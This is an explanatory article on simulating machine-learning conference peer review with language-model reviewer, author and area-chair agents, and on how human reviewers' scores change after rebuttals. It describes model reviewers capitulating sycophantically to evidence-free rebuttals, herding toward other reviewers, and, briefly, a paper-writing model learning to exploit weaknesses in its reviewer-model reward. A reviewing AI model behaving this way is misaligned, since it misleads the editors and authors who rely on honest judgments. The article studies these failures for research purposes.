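# Simulated peer review with language-model reviewers and author rebuttals

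## Peer review with author responses, and why it is simulated

In peer review, independent researchers judge a piece of work before a journal or conference publishes it. The main venues in machine learning are annual conferences, and the large ones let authors answer their reviewers in a written rebuttal, or author response, before anyone decides whether to accept the paper. Since 2024, researchers have also simulated the whole exchange with language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text. The models write the reviews and the rebuttal, discuss the paper, and recommend acceptance or rejection. Some researchers do this to learn how human reviewing works. Others want a machine that can review real papers, or papers that other machines wrote.

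Human peer review already takes place on a very large scale. In its retrospective on the 2026 round, the International Conference on Learning Representations, or ICLR (2026), counted 19,525 valid submissions. Of these, 13,763 reached a decision, based on 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people.

### One paper, from submission to decision

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, NeurIPS (2026), sets out the stages of peer review in a handbook for authors, reviewers and chairs. We can illustrate them with a real review, which ICLR prints in its reviewer guide as an example of good practice. The paper under review proposed Dual-AC, a method in reinforcement learning (where a program learns by trial and reward) that trains two components together, one choosing actions and one estimating how good they are. The paper's passage through the NeurIPS procedure, as described here, is invented.

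Each reviewer first reads the anonymous paper and fills in a form without having seen the other reviews. The form has ratings from 1 to 4 for quality, clarity, significance and originality, an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. An overall score of 3 is a borderline reject, and 4 is a borderline accept. Reviewers read separately so that if one misreads a proof, the others may still read it correctly. NeurIPS also wants three to five questions for the authors, and it strongly encourages reviewers to state what would raise or lower their score. The Dual-AC reviewer offered a higher score in return for clarifications. The reviewer asked whether Theorem 2 was new, since an earlier paper seemed to have proved it, how one line of a proof followed from the line before, and how the method's multi-step setting affected performance and computing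 time.

The reviews then go to the area chair, who handles a batch of papers and recommends a decision on each. At NeurIPS, the area chair summarizes and judges the reviews in an initial meta-review before the authors reply. The meta-review lists the questions that could change the outcome, so that the authors can focus on those instead of minor complaints. An area chair who lists such questions should be ready to accept the paper if the authors answer them all.

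The authors then write a rebuttal to correct misreadings and supply missing facts. NeurIPS allows 10,000 characters of rebuttal per review. Its authors may report new results but may not revise the paper, and the recommendation is still based on the original submission. ICLR lets authors revise during the discussion, and its rules for 2027 add a tenth page at that point to make room for new results. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has three rounds (rebuttal, reviewer follow-up, author follow-up) of at most 5,000 characters each. Anyone building a simulation has to choose among these arrangements, because they determine whether an author can repair the paper or only argue for it. In the invented story, the Dual-AC authors name the assumption that separates their theorem from the earlier one, write out the missing step and add a table of running times.

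In the discussion, reviewers read one another's reviews and the authors' replies. Authors can take part at first, but not in the last phase. The aim is to settle differences, especially on borderline papers, and NeurIPS asks reviewers to revise their reviews when they learn something new. Its handbook calls consensus valuable but not mandatory, and notes that chairs only rarely overrule a unanimous panel. Agreement among reviewers therefore carries great weight in the decision, however they reached it.

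Finally, the area chair rewrites the meta-review. The new version must state whether the author response dealt with the issues in the first version and explain the recommendation. An area chair who goes against all the reviewers must write a justification as thorough as a full review. Senior area chairs compare decisions across area chairs to keep standards consistent, and the program chairs decide the hard cases.

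### Reviewer agents

A reviewer agent is a language model prompted or trained to review and score papers. The simplest kind receives a paper and the conference's instructions and returns a review. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a study that took this approach with six OpenAI models, which scored 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference on nine criteria. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompting alone tends to produce generic and overly positive reviews, and many developers have turned to further training on human reviews. One system in the survey, OpenReviewer, is a small open model trained on 79,000 expert reviews.

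Other developers divide the job into steps. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* describes a system that Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) built for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26). The system examines a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn. The model can run code while checking evaluations and correctness, and search the web while judging significance. It then drafts a review, critiques the draft for unsupported claims and writes a final version.

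Writing a review with a language model's help is different from simulating one. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML 2026 that banned some reviewers from using language models and allowed others limited use. The policy had almost no effect on paper scores or decisions, but in a survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model anyway. Recent "human" reviews, with which reviewer agents are usually compared, are therefore partly machine-assisted, which blurs the comparison between people and machines.

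### Two purposes

One purpose of simulation is to study human review. Records of past conferences are hard to learn from because many factors varied at once, some causes left no trace in the data, and much of the material is confidential. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave these reasons for building *AgentReview*, the first peer review simulation with language models, which lets an experimenter separate those factors. Simulation is also cheap and permits experiments that nobody could run on real people. For example, *CABAL* (2026) uses simulated participants to trace the effects of collusive bidding, in which reviewers ask for particular papers as part of a secret arrangement with the authors.

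The other purpose is to replace reviewers or add to them. *Generative Adversarial Reviews* (2024) presents agents that give researchers feedback on demand, over several rounds. AAAI-26 provided a model's review alongside the human ones. Reviewer agents are also part of automated research systems, in which AI agents propose ideas, run experiments and write papers. In CycleResearcher, which Wu and colleagues describe, a model trained to imitate human review scores supplies the reward for another model that writes manuscripts. Training adjusts the writing model to increase this reward, so it can learn to exploit any weakness in the reviewer.

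Simulating human review and judging papers call for different tests. A simulation succeeds when its reviewers behave as people do, faults included. If human reviewers give way to a confident colleague, the simulated ones should too, and about as often. The same behaviour is a defect in a system meant to judge papers. An agent that changed its score only for good evidence would judge papers very well, but it would be a poor model of a tired volunteer with several reviews due.

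Some simulated review scores neither reproduce the human process nor sort the papers, though the comments beside them may still be useful. Four of the six models in Verma's study accepted nearly every manuscript, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Verma set no target acceptance rate, which may explain part of the gap, and the newest of the six models dates from 2025.

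### Four reasons why a score moves

A score change is a reviewer's score after the rebuttal or discussion minus the same reviewer's first score for that paper. If the Dual-AC reviewer starts at 4 and ends at 5, that one-point change could have come about in four different ways.

1. New information. The authors wrote out the missing step, the reviewer checked it, and it holds. The information need only be new to the reviewer, so a pointer to an overlooked passage in the paper counts. It can also lower a score, for instance when the running times turn out to be terrible. This is the movement that rebuttals exist to produce.

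2. Capitulation. The reviewer drops a valid criticism, or raises the score, although the reply gives no good reason to. The authors might have written only that the proof is standard and the concern unfounded. That would be an evidence-free rebuttal: a confident contradiction with no new data, argument or pointer to the paper. Language models are open to this because of sycophancy, their tendency to agree with the person they are answering at the expense of accuracy.

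3. Other reviewers' influence. Two colleagues gave the paper a 5, and the third reviewer joined them. If a colleague explained why the theorem is new, the change is as sound as one that the authors' own explanation brings about. If the reviewer moved only because the others stood at 5, it is herding.

4. Random variation between runs. A language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so the same model with the same paper and the same instructions can return a different score. Nothing in the rebuttal caused the change.

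People yield to pressure too, and ICLR 2026 had an extreme case. During the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. Reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment followed, and reviewers felt pressed to change their scores. The organisers could not tell honest changes from forced ones by looking at the scores, so they restored every score to its state before the rebuttal. They also assigned new area chairs, who had to judge where each discussion would have led.

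There is early evidence from models for the third reason. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) summarises a December 2026 study in which Yuxiang Wei and colleagues ran eight models from different developers on 1,404 conference submissions. After the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but agreed no better with human ratings. Human ratings can be wrong, but if the models had mainly been passing on sound reasons, one would expect agreement with those ratings to improve at least somewhat.

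A model's review scores can change between runs even without a rebuttal. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports a University of Auckland study in which models reviewed ICLR papers ten times each. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave identical scores on all ten runs for only 56.5% of the papers. Its scores varied for the other 43.5%, which is the figure the article's title should have given for drift.

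Random variation between runs can look like the effect of a rebuttal. Suppose a model gives a certain paper a 4 on half its runs and a 5 on the other half. If it scores the paper twice, independently, the second score is higher than the first a quarter of the time. Among cases where the first score was 4, which a study of rebuttals to lukewarm reviews would select, the second score is higher half the time. If a rebuttal came between the two scores, an experimenter might conclude that it had persuaded half the reviewers. In practice, the model's context often includes its first review when it scores again, which may keep the second score closer to the first. Experimenters therefore have to measure how much scores change when the model rescores papers without a rebuttal.

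An unchanged score is also hard to interpret. The reviewer may have correctly judged the reply to be weak, or may be anchoring, which means staying too close to a first score after learning something that should change it.

### Model reviews in use, and what their quality leaves open

At AAAI-26, all 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review, at less than a dollar each. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers. Biswas and colleagues surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead in finding technical errors. They also found the AI reviews more likely to focus too much on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Only 13.8% of the committee members said that the AI review had changed their evaluation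 of the paper. Because people chose whether to answer, the results may not represent the views of all authors and committee members. AAAI has announced another "non-decisional" AI review for its 2027 conference.

In October 2026, King and Worthington made a stronger claim in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, which compared AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well for careful comments on drafts. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the AI reviews, and GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged each pair. The judge saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if the judge chose it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). The AI review ranked higher in 87 to 100% of pairs, depending on the review area,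 and did better on every measure that King and Worthington could construct. Three former journal editors, who did not know that a model had written one review in each pair, chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements (Turner, 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*). The AI reviews also contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the human reviews.

Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, lists several objections: almost all the papers were quantitative, a language model generated the dimensions of comparison, and the editors probably lacked expertise in the papers' fields. The last objection is the strongest, because an editor from outside the field can judge a review's thoroughness more easily than its accuracy. It does not overturn the result, however, because King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts, and the AI reviews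 kept their lead even after the human reviews were rewritten in the AI's style.

But each AI review in the experiment came from a single isolated call to the model. No author answered it, and the model never had to decide whether to stand by what it had written. AAAI-26 did let authors respond to the AI review, but that review had no score to change. Neither study would have detected a reviewer that found every flaw in a paper and then withdrew all its criticisms at the first confident denial. That weakness would matter under one of King and Worthington's own proposals for journals, in which authors would submit their paper with an AI review and a letter explaining where they disagree with it. If an editor gives that letter to another model to assess, the outcome depends on how well the model judges rebuttals, which neither study measured.

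## How a simulated review conference is built

To test how a model judges rebuttals, an experimenter needs a first review with a score, a reply from the authors, and a second score. AgentReview, a simulation that Jin and colleagues published in 2024, produces all three, and later projects have reused its stages and prompts. The builder of such a simulation must decide what each agent reads, what instructions it gets, and what the author can offer in a rebuttal. Even before a reviewer reads a rebuttal, some of these decisions determine much of how the scores will change.

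### AgentReview's five phases

AgentReview takes each paper through five phases, with three reviewer agents, an author agent and an area chair. All of these agents run on a November 2023 version of GPT-4. Jin and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini, but these models either wrote superficial, overly generous reviews or ran into content filters that removed critical comments.

1. Reviewer assessment. Each reviewer reads the manuscript without access to the other reviews. It comments on significance and novelty, lists reasons for acceptance and for rejection, suggests improvements and gives a rating from 1 to 10.

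2. Author–reviewer discussion. The author agent answers each review with a rebuttal, in which it can clear up misunderstandings, defend its methods and concede valid points.

3. Reviewer–area chair discussion. The area chair asks the reviewers to reconsider their initial ratings. They take the rebuttals into account and write updated reviews with new ratings.

4. Meta-review. The area chair draws on the reviews, rebuttals, discussion and ratings, adds its own observations, and writes a meta-review with a score.

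5. Decision. The area chair compares the meta-reviews of ten papers and accepts three or four. The quota reflects ICLR's average acceptance rate of 32% from 2020 to 2023.

A score change in AgentReview is therefore the phase 3 rating minus the phase 1 rating. The updated reviews average 190 words, compared with 438 for the first reviews, which leaves little room to judge whether the author has answered each criticism. AgentReview and most of its successors begin after the reviewers have their papers. *CABAL* also simulates how reviewers bid for papers and how the conference assigns them.

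The papers are 523 real ICLR submissions from 2020 to 2023. ICLR rejected 350 of them and accepted the rest as 125 posters, 29 spotlights and 19 orals, listed from the lowest grade of acceptance to the highest. The agents receive the title, abstract, main text and captions, but not the figures, so a reviewer cannot check an author's claim that a plot already answers a criticism. ICLR publishes its submissions and reviews, and GPT-4 may have been trained on some of them.

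To check the content of the simulated reviews, Jin and colleagues had the model give four reasons to accept or reject each of 100 papers and compared these with the human reviewers' main comments. At least two of the four reasons matched for 90% of the papers, and all four matched for 39%, which suggests that the first reviews raise fairly realistic points. This does not show whether the ratings later change as human ratings do, and Jin and colleagues list the lack of a direct comparison with real outcomes as a limitation. They argue that human reviewers differ too much in commitment, intention and knowledge to provide a consistent baseline. That is a good reason not to compare individual papers, but averages over hundreds of papers would be less affected by these differences, and other researchers have since collected human scores from before and after rebuttals.

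### From review to meta-review: "Image as Set of Points"

The appendix to AgentReview prints the simulated documents for one submission, "Image as Set of Points". "Image as Set of Points" proposed Context Clusters, an image-recognition network that treats a picture as an unordered set of points and sorts them into groups. Most image-recognition networks instead slide small filters across the picture (convolution) or learn which parts of the picture to relate to one another (attention).

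The simulated reviewer gave the paper a 5. It praised the new idea, competitive results, visualisations and public code. Its reasons for rejection were small gains over existing methods, no comparison of computing time and memory use with recent rivals, an unclear explanation of the clustering, and no tests of the network on unfamiliar kinds of data.

The author agent conceded almost every point, and its rebuttal contains no new results. It defended the small gains by saying that the aim was a new paradigm, not the best performance. In response to the other criticisms, it promised more extensive tests of the network's components, an efficiency comparison, diagrams, pseudocode, details of the training set-up and experiments on unfamiliar data.

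The area chair also gave the paper a 5. According to the meta-review, the reviewers appreciated the author's commitment but kept their ratings "since there's no updated manuscript at this stage". Keeping the ratings is defensible, since raising a score for promises alone would be capitulating.

Jin and colleagues also print a human review of the same paper, which makes a more specific request. The network divides the picture into local regions before clustering, and the reviewer suspected that this step might explain much of the good performance. The reviewer asked the authors to remove the step, measure the effect, and compare the network with Swin, an attention-based network that uses similar regions. Human authors could run that experiment during the rebuttal period and report whether the suspicion was right, but AgentReview's author agent could not. Jin and colleagues list this first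 among their limitations and attribute it to language models' inability to produce new data. The agents in automated research systems do run experiments, however, so a simulation built today could give its author agent the same tools.

### Traits, area-chair styles and reused reviews

Jin and colleagues change only one feature of the conference in each experiment. Reviewers can differ in three traits: commitment (responsible or irresponsible), intention (benign or malicious) and knowledge (knowledgeable or not). A paragraph in the prompt sets the trait. The malicious reviewer, for example, has a harsh style that "often aims more at rejection than constructive critique". An area chair can be authoritarian and mostly ignore the reviewers, conformist and mostly follow them, or inclusive and combine their opinions with its own. In the baseline condition, no agent has a special trait. Other conditions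 reveal that the authors are famous, remove the numerical ratings, or remove the rebuttal and the discussion after it.

These prompts determine part of the outcome. The irresponsible reviewer's instructions include the sentence "You do not like to discuss in the reviewer-AC discussion", so its silence there is not a finding. The other agents' behavior is informative because their instructions have not changed. Other simulations vary the reviewers in different ways. *ReviewerToo* (2025) models a range of reviewing philosophies, and *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses six characters, including a bluffer who sounds confident after reading only part of the paper.

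Jin and colleagues saved money by reusing first reviews and rebuttals from the baseline wherever they could. When a condition replaced one normal reviewer with an irresponsible one, they generated new reviews only for that reviewer. AgentReview produced 9,414 meta-reviews, or 18 per paper. Using three new reviewers for each meta-review would have required 54 first reviews per paper, but the simulation generated at most 20. The experiments cost about $2,780 in total.

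Reuse also makes conditions easier to compare. When two conditions start from the same reviews, a difference between their final ratings cannot come from chance variation in those reviews. But the 18 results for a paper are not independent, because if the baseline reviewers misread the paper, the misreading carries over into most of the conditions. Reuse also removes only part of the random variation, because the later phases run afresh each time. A second run of the unchanged baseline would show how many decisions change by chance, but Jin and colleagues do not list one among their settings.

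### Datasets of real exchanges

Other researchers start from what human reviewers and authors wrote. *Peer Review as A Multi-Turn and Long-Context Dialogue with Role-Based Interactions* (Tan, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReviewMT, a dataset built from 26,841 papers and 92,017 reviews. The papers come from ICLR (2017 to 2024) and the journal *Nature Communications* (2023). ReviewMT presents peer review as a four-turn conversation. The reviewer describes strengths and weaknesses and asks questions, the author responds, the reviewer writes a final comment with a score, and a decision maker writes the meta-review and accepts or rejects the paper. A model trained on these conversations can play any of the roles.

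Tan and colleagues tested seven open models on 100 ICLR papers from 2024. Before training on ReviewMT, the models usually failed to give a score, and the best model gave one in only 19% of its final reviews. After training, five of the seven gave a score in more than 70% of cases, and the scores differed from the human scores by about one point on average. These were early models, and newer ones no longer have trouble producing a score in the right format.

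ReviewMT lacks some of the data needed to study rebuttals. It stores a score only in the third turn, after the author's response, because ICLR's data for some years contain no initial rating, so nobody can compute a score change from it. Tan and colleagues also note that the records for 2023 and 2024 lack replies from the rebuttal phase. Those years supply 48% of the ICLR papers and the whole ICLR test set, so testing on it provides little evidence of how a trained model handles a rebuttal.

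Researchers who have only the final score can also mistakenly pair it with the text of the first review. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) measures the effect of this mismatch on a task in which models predict a review's score from its text. Models appeared more accurate when they were graded against the score from after the rebuttal than against the initial score, even though the text was written before the rebuttal. The mismatch also changed which model ranked first, from Qwen3.5-27B on the initial scores to the smaller Qwen3.5-9B on the final ones.

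*Re²* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset that avoids both problems. It contains 19,926 initial submissions and 70,668 reviews from 24 conferences and 21 workshops, 53,818 rebuttals and discussions for 14,830 of the papers, and scores from before and after the rebuttal. Many older datasets contain revised papers, so Zhang and colleagues used the last version of each paper from before the submission deadline. With revised papers, the training data can pair a complaint about a missing experiment with a manuscript that already includes it, and a model may learn to make complaints that have no basis in the text.

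Zhang and colleagues cleaned the raw discussions extensively. Authors often split a long reply into several posts to stay within a character limit, so Zhang and colleagues joined these posts into one turn. They also inserted authors' general replies to all reviewers into each conversation as reference material, and removed final posts that only reminded a silent reviewer to respond. Removing these reminders makes the conversations easier to learn from, but it also removes one way authors put pressure on reviewers without offering new information.

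Zhang and colleagues then tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Without further training, both accepted all 1,000 test papers, which made them right 60% of the time. Training raised this to 62% and 63%. In the rebuttal conversations, the trained Llama model scored highest for quality and accuracy, but the judge was another copy of Llama-3.1-8B, which may favour its own style. The other measures count overlap with human wording and meaning. None of these results shows whether a reviewer gave in to a poor reply.

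### ReViewGraph: predicting a decision from a debate

In *Automatic Paper Reviewing with Heterogeneous Graph Reasoning over LLM-Simulated Reviewer-Author Debates*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) simulate the exchange to predict whether ICLR accepted a paper. Their system, ReViewGraph, has three reviewers, an author and a senior reviewer who directs the debate. The reviewers comment on the paper, the author replies point by point, and the reviewers then revise or reaffirm their opinions. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, plays every role. Unlike AgentReview's agents, it can process the paper's figures.

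A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, turns the transcript into a graph. Each opinion is a node, and so is the paper's title. Links between an author's opinion and a reviewer's record whether the author accepts, rejects or clarifies the point, proposes a compromise, expands on it or stays neutral. Links between reviewers' opinions record, for example, agreement or disagreement. Each reviewer's opinion is also linked to one of four criteria: novelty of the method, clarity of motivation, completeness of the experiments and quality of the writing.

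A neural network trained on past ICLR decisions then takes the graph as input. Each node starts as a list of numbers that represents its text. The network repeatedly adds a weighted sum of the neighbouring nodes' numbers to each node's own. The weights depend on the type of link, so an author's rejection of a criticism can count differently from a clarification. Finally, the network averages the nodes of each type, joins the averages into one list and uses it to calculate the probability of acceptance.

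ReViewGraph predicted 66 to 72% of decisions correctly, depending on the year, and the best rival systems reached 61 to 64%. Predicting acceptance for every paper would have been right 53 to 58% of the time. The exchange between reviewers and authors seems to have contributed little to this lead. When Li and colleagues removed the links between reviewers' and authors' opinions, the system got two more papers wrong out of 276 for 2023, one more out of 292 for 2024 and five more out of 388 for 2025. Removing the title added more errors than this in every year. The authors' opinions stayed in the graph as unlinked nodes, so their wording could still have helped.

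### Choices that shape the score change

The printed outputs of ReViewGraph have the same weakness as the AgentReview example. In one, the author agent accepts all seven listed criticisms and promises improvements in a revised version. When the author agent concedes everything, an unchanged score is hard to interpret. Jin and colleagues found that removing the rebuttal and the discussion from AgentReview changed the final decisions little, and they suggest anchoring as one explanation. But the reviewers may have been right to give no credit for promises. To test this, the experimenter needs some rebuttals that actually answer the criticisms.

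The prompts can also build in score changes directly. Jin and colleagues offer a public demo in which visitors can run AgentReview on their own papers. Its prompts bar reviewers from giving a 7 or higher before the rebuttal unless the paper is exceptionally original and significantly advances the state of the art. Suppose the model would otherwise give a strong paper an 8. Under this rule it starts at 6 and is free to move to 8 after the rebuttal, whatever the author wrote. An experimenter might then credit the rebuttal with the two-point rise. The demo's description of a 5 includes the phrase "I can be persuaded if my co-reviewers think otherwise", which invites herding at a very common score, since most papers in AgentReview's baseline averaged between 5 and 5.25.

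The published experiments may or may not have used these rules, since the paper's appendix prints the role descriptions and traits but no scoring rules. The demo also conflicts with the printed example. It instructs the area chair not to mention that the manuscript is unrevised and to assume that the authors have made all the changes they promised, but in the example the area chair cites the lack of a revised manuscript as the reason for the unchanged ratings. Either Jin and colleagues added the instruction later or the model ignored it. If the cap on early scores did apply, it cannot have had much effect on the baseline average, which rose by only 0.06 points. The area chair's instruction is the bigger problem for anyone who uses the demo's prompts today, because under it the area chair should give a promised experiment the same credit as a finished one.

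Some simulations reuse prompts from earlier ones. Li and colleagues repeat AgentReview's role descriptions for the reviewer, author and area chair almost word for word, and *LLM-REVal* (2025) also builds its reviewers on AgentReview. If a reused prompt distorts the scores, several apparently independent studies may share the distortion.

Using one model for every role creates a related problem. In the ReViewGraph outputs, two reviewers make the same criticism of the same paper in identical words, and the graph records this as agreement. Three copies of one model are likely to miss the same problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people. The roles can also get mixed up. Some statements that the graph attributes to the author are complaints that the authors have given no specific details, which is what a reviewer would write. Giving the author and the reviewers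 different models would reduce the overlap and let an experimenter test whether reviewers are easier to persuade when the rebuttal comes from their own model.

Designers must also choose whether a reviewer sees its first score when it scores again. AgentReview's request to "reconsider" the initial ratings suggests that it does, though Jin and colleagues do not state this outright. ReViewGraph's printed prompt is a single conversation in which the model plays reviewer, then author, then area chair, with the earlier ratings visible throughout. Hiding the first score keeps it from anchoring the second, but the second then varies more by chance. The request to reconsider may itself change the scores, because it hints that the first rating was wrong. A control run without a rebuttal should therefore include the same request.

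Simulations also differ in how many replies the author can give. AgentReview, ReviewMT and ReViewGraph all allow one reply per review, although Tan and colleagues call their format "multi-turn" and Li and colleagues call theirs "multi-round". The reviewer can update its opinion after that reply but cannot get an answer to a follow-up question. *DIAGPaper* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) allows a longer argument. Its system splits each review into separate weaknesses, and the author agent contests them one by one for up to three rounds. The agent must check each weakness against the paper and rate its validity and the strength of the evidence. The system then drops weaknesses whose combined rating is too low, which removes about 40 to 60% of the total.

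DIAGPaper produces a list of weaknesses and no score change, but it illustrates a tradeoff in longer exchanges. Extra rounds let a reviewer ask for a missing step and check it, but they also give a persistent author more chances to talk the reviewer out of a valid criticism. DIAGPaper's final lists matched human reviews better than those of AgentReview and other systems, so it probably does not discard good criticisms in large numbers. But that comparison covers the whole system and does not isolate the rebuttal step.

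The rule for accepting papers determines whether a change in scores affects decisions. If rebuttals raised every rating by half a point, AgentReview's area chair would still have to choose three or four papers out of ten, and would probably choose the same ones. Jin and colleagues similarly suggest that rebuttals may have little effect on decisions because all the papers improve and their order stays the same. *LLM-REVal* accepts every paper with an average rating of at least 6, so the same increase would get a paper with a 5.6 accepted. AgentReview's quota also makes decisions under different conditions look more alike than they are. Two area chairs that each accepted 32% of the papers at random would still agree on about 56% of them (0.32² + 0.68²).

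AgentReview's reviewers respond to the rebuttal and take part in the group discussion in the same phase, so a rating that rises there may reflect the author's answer, another reviewer's opinion or both. The condition without rebuttals does not separate these influences, because it also removes the discussion. Huang and colleagues isolate the influence of other reviewers by leaving out the author. Their reviewers read one another's reviews and may then revise their own. Huang and colleagues omit rebuttals partly because AgentReview found that they play a limited role in simulated review. But AgentReview's author agent could promise experiments and never run them, so this finding is weak evidence of what a rebuttal with real results would do.

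## How human reviewers' scores move after a rebuttal

Human reviewers at ICLR raise about one score in five after a rebuttal. A simulation meant to behave like a real conference should come close to that rate, and its scores should move in the same direction and under the same circumstances as human reviewers' scores do.

OpenReview, the website that hosts ICLR's reviews, displays only the latest version of each review, so the first scores are easily lost. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) saved the scores for the 2024 and 2025 conferences when the reviews came out and again after the rebuttals, which gave them both scores for 73,231 reviews. The 2026 round has no comparable record because ICLR reverted its reviews on 28 November 2025 after reviewers' names leaked.

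### How often scores change

In 2025, reviewers raised 23% of the scores, lowered 1% and left the rest unchanged. Because most papers have four reviews, the share of papers whose average score rose was larger, at 51% in 2025 and 42% in 2024. The average score across all reviews rose by 0.37 points in 2025 and 0.28 in 2024, compared with 0.06 in AgentReview's baseline.

The size of a score change depends partly on the rating scale. ICLR's scale in those years was 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so a reviewer raising a 3 had to add at least two points. The most common changes were from 5 to 6, from 6 to 8 and from 3 to 5, in that order. If a simulation lets its agents use every whole number from 1 to 10, the same change of opinion may produce a smaller change in score.

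Other conferences have had quite different rates. Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019) analysed the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*. *From peer review nuances to best practices* covers EMNLP 2025, another language-processing conference. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) cite a figure for NeurIPS 2016 in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*.

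| Conference | Reviews | Changed | Raised | Lowered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 46,353 | 24.5% | 23.1% | 1.4% | Kargaran and colleagues |
| ICLR 2024 | 26,878 | 18.7% | 17.4% | 1.3% | Kargaran and colleagues |
| EMNLP 2025 | 3,006 | 29.7% | not given | not given | *From peer review nuances to best practices* |
| ACL 2018 | 3,870 | 12.7% | 6.3% | 6.4% | Gao and colleagues |
| NeurIPS 2016 | 12,154 | 9.8% | not given | not given | Liu and colleagues |

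At EMNLP, most changes were only half a point, but about two-thirds of those crossed a line between recommendation levels.

ACL reviewers lowered scores as often as they raised them, while at ICLR nearly every change was an increase. The rules probably explain some of this difference, since ICLR authors can revise the paper and discuss it with the reviewer, whereas ACL authors could only write a response. The two conferences also differ in field, year and scale. A simulation should be compared with a conference whose rules it copies, because a model that never lowers a score would seem almost normal by ICLR's pattern but very unusual by ACL's.

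### What predicts a change

Kargaran and colleagues used a statistical model to predict whether a reviewer would raise, lower or keep a score. The model gives each feature a weight for each outcome, and the weights can be compared because the features are on a common scale. They used GPT-4o to label the strategies in the rebuttals for a sample of 4,000 papers.

The reviewer's first score had the largest weight in predicting an increase, at −1.01, so low scores were the most likely to rise. The average of the other reviewers' scores followed at +0.55. The authors' rebuttal strategies had smaller weights, such as +0.23 for clarification backed by evidence and −0.29 for a generic or vague defence. These two weights varied by 0.10 and 0.15 across repeated runs, so the exact order of the strategies is unreliable.

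Unsupported agreement or disagreement had a weight of +0.19, almost as high as the weight for evidence. Concessions may account for most of this effect, because the category combines authors who simply concede a point with authors who simply deny it, and disagreement as a general stance had a negative weight. The result therefore doesn't necessarily show that reviewers give in to rebuttals without evidence.

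Reviewers of the same paper also moved closer together. The average gap between two reviewers' scores shrank by 9 to 10%, and by 41 to 48% for papers that ICLR chose for oral presentation. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) examines papers with one score at least two points below each of the others. Reviewers raised half of these low scores. A lone low score is more likely than most to rest on a misreading that the authors can correct, which could explain the increases. Herding could also explain them, though a randomised trial at ICML 2020 found no evidence of it in reviewers' discussions.

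Gao and colleagues had found a similar pattern at ACL 2018. They too predicted whether scores would rise, fall or stay the same, and measured the predictions with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights the three outcomes equally. Always predicting "no change" scored 0.301. A model given only the reviewers' first scores and confidence ratings scored 0.526, and adding features of the author response raised this to 0.540. The strongest predictor was the gap between a reviewer's score and the average of the other reviewers' scores, an effect Gao and colleagues attributed to peer pressure. The response features improved predictions somewhat more for borderline papers, from 0.495 to 0.522.

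This paper is the main source for the view that rebuttals have only a marginal effect, but its evidence is limited. Its features measured a response's length, politeness, specificity, similarity to the review and general convincingness, but not whether the answer was correct. Convincingness was scored by a model trained on web debates. The main test had only 80 score increases and 60 decreases, and only 31% of authors had agreed to share their responses.

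Gao and colleagues also rated the authors' answers to about 300 criticisms by hand. Strong answers gave line numbers and figures, and often disagreed with the reviewer. Weak answers were usually polite, admitted the problem and made vague promises to fix it, much as AgentReview's author agent did.

### Reviews that read better than their scores

A reviewer's text and score do not always match, and the mismatch helps to predict how the score will change after a rebuttal. In *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement*, Louis, Vanleke and colleagues (2026) studied 73,000 reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025. Judging by the years and the number of reviews, they used almost the same records as Kargaran and colleagues, so neither analysis independently confirms the other.

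Louis and colleagues removed the scores from the first reviews and had Gemini Flash 3.0 infer each score from the remaining text. They then compared the inferred scores with the real ones. Reviewers later raised their scores in 8.3% of cases where the text read as less favourable than the score, and in 31.9% of cases where it read as more favourable.

Several things could produce this difference. Some reviewers may hold back a point so that they can raise the score after the rebuttal. Others may want to give a score that the scale doesn't offer. If there is no 7, a reviewer who thinks a paper deserves one has to choose 6 or 8, and a modest answer from the authors may be enough to raise a 6 to an 8. In both cases, the reviewer was already close to the higher score before the rebuttal. A mild text may also mean that the criticisms are easy to answer. Finally, a model that infers scores from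 review texts is likely to guess towards the middle of the scale, so its guesses would tend to be above very low scores, and low scores rise more often anyway.

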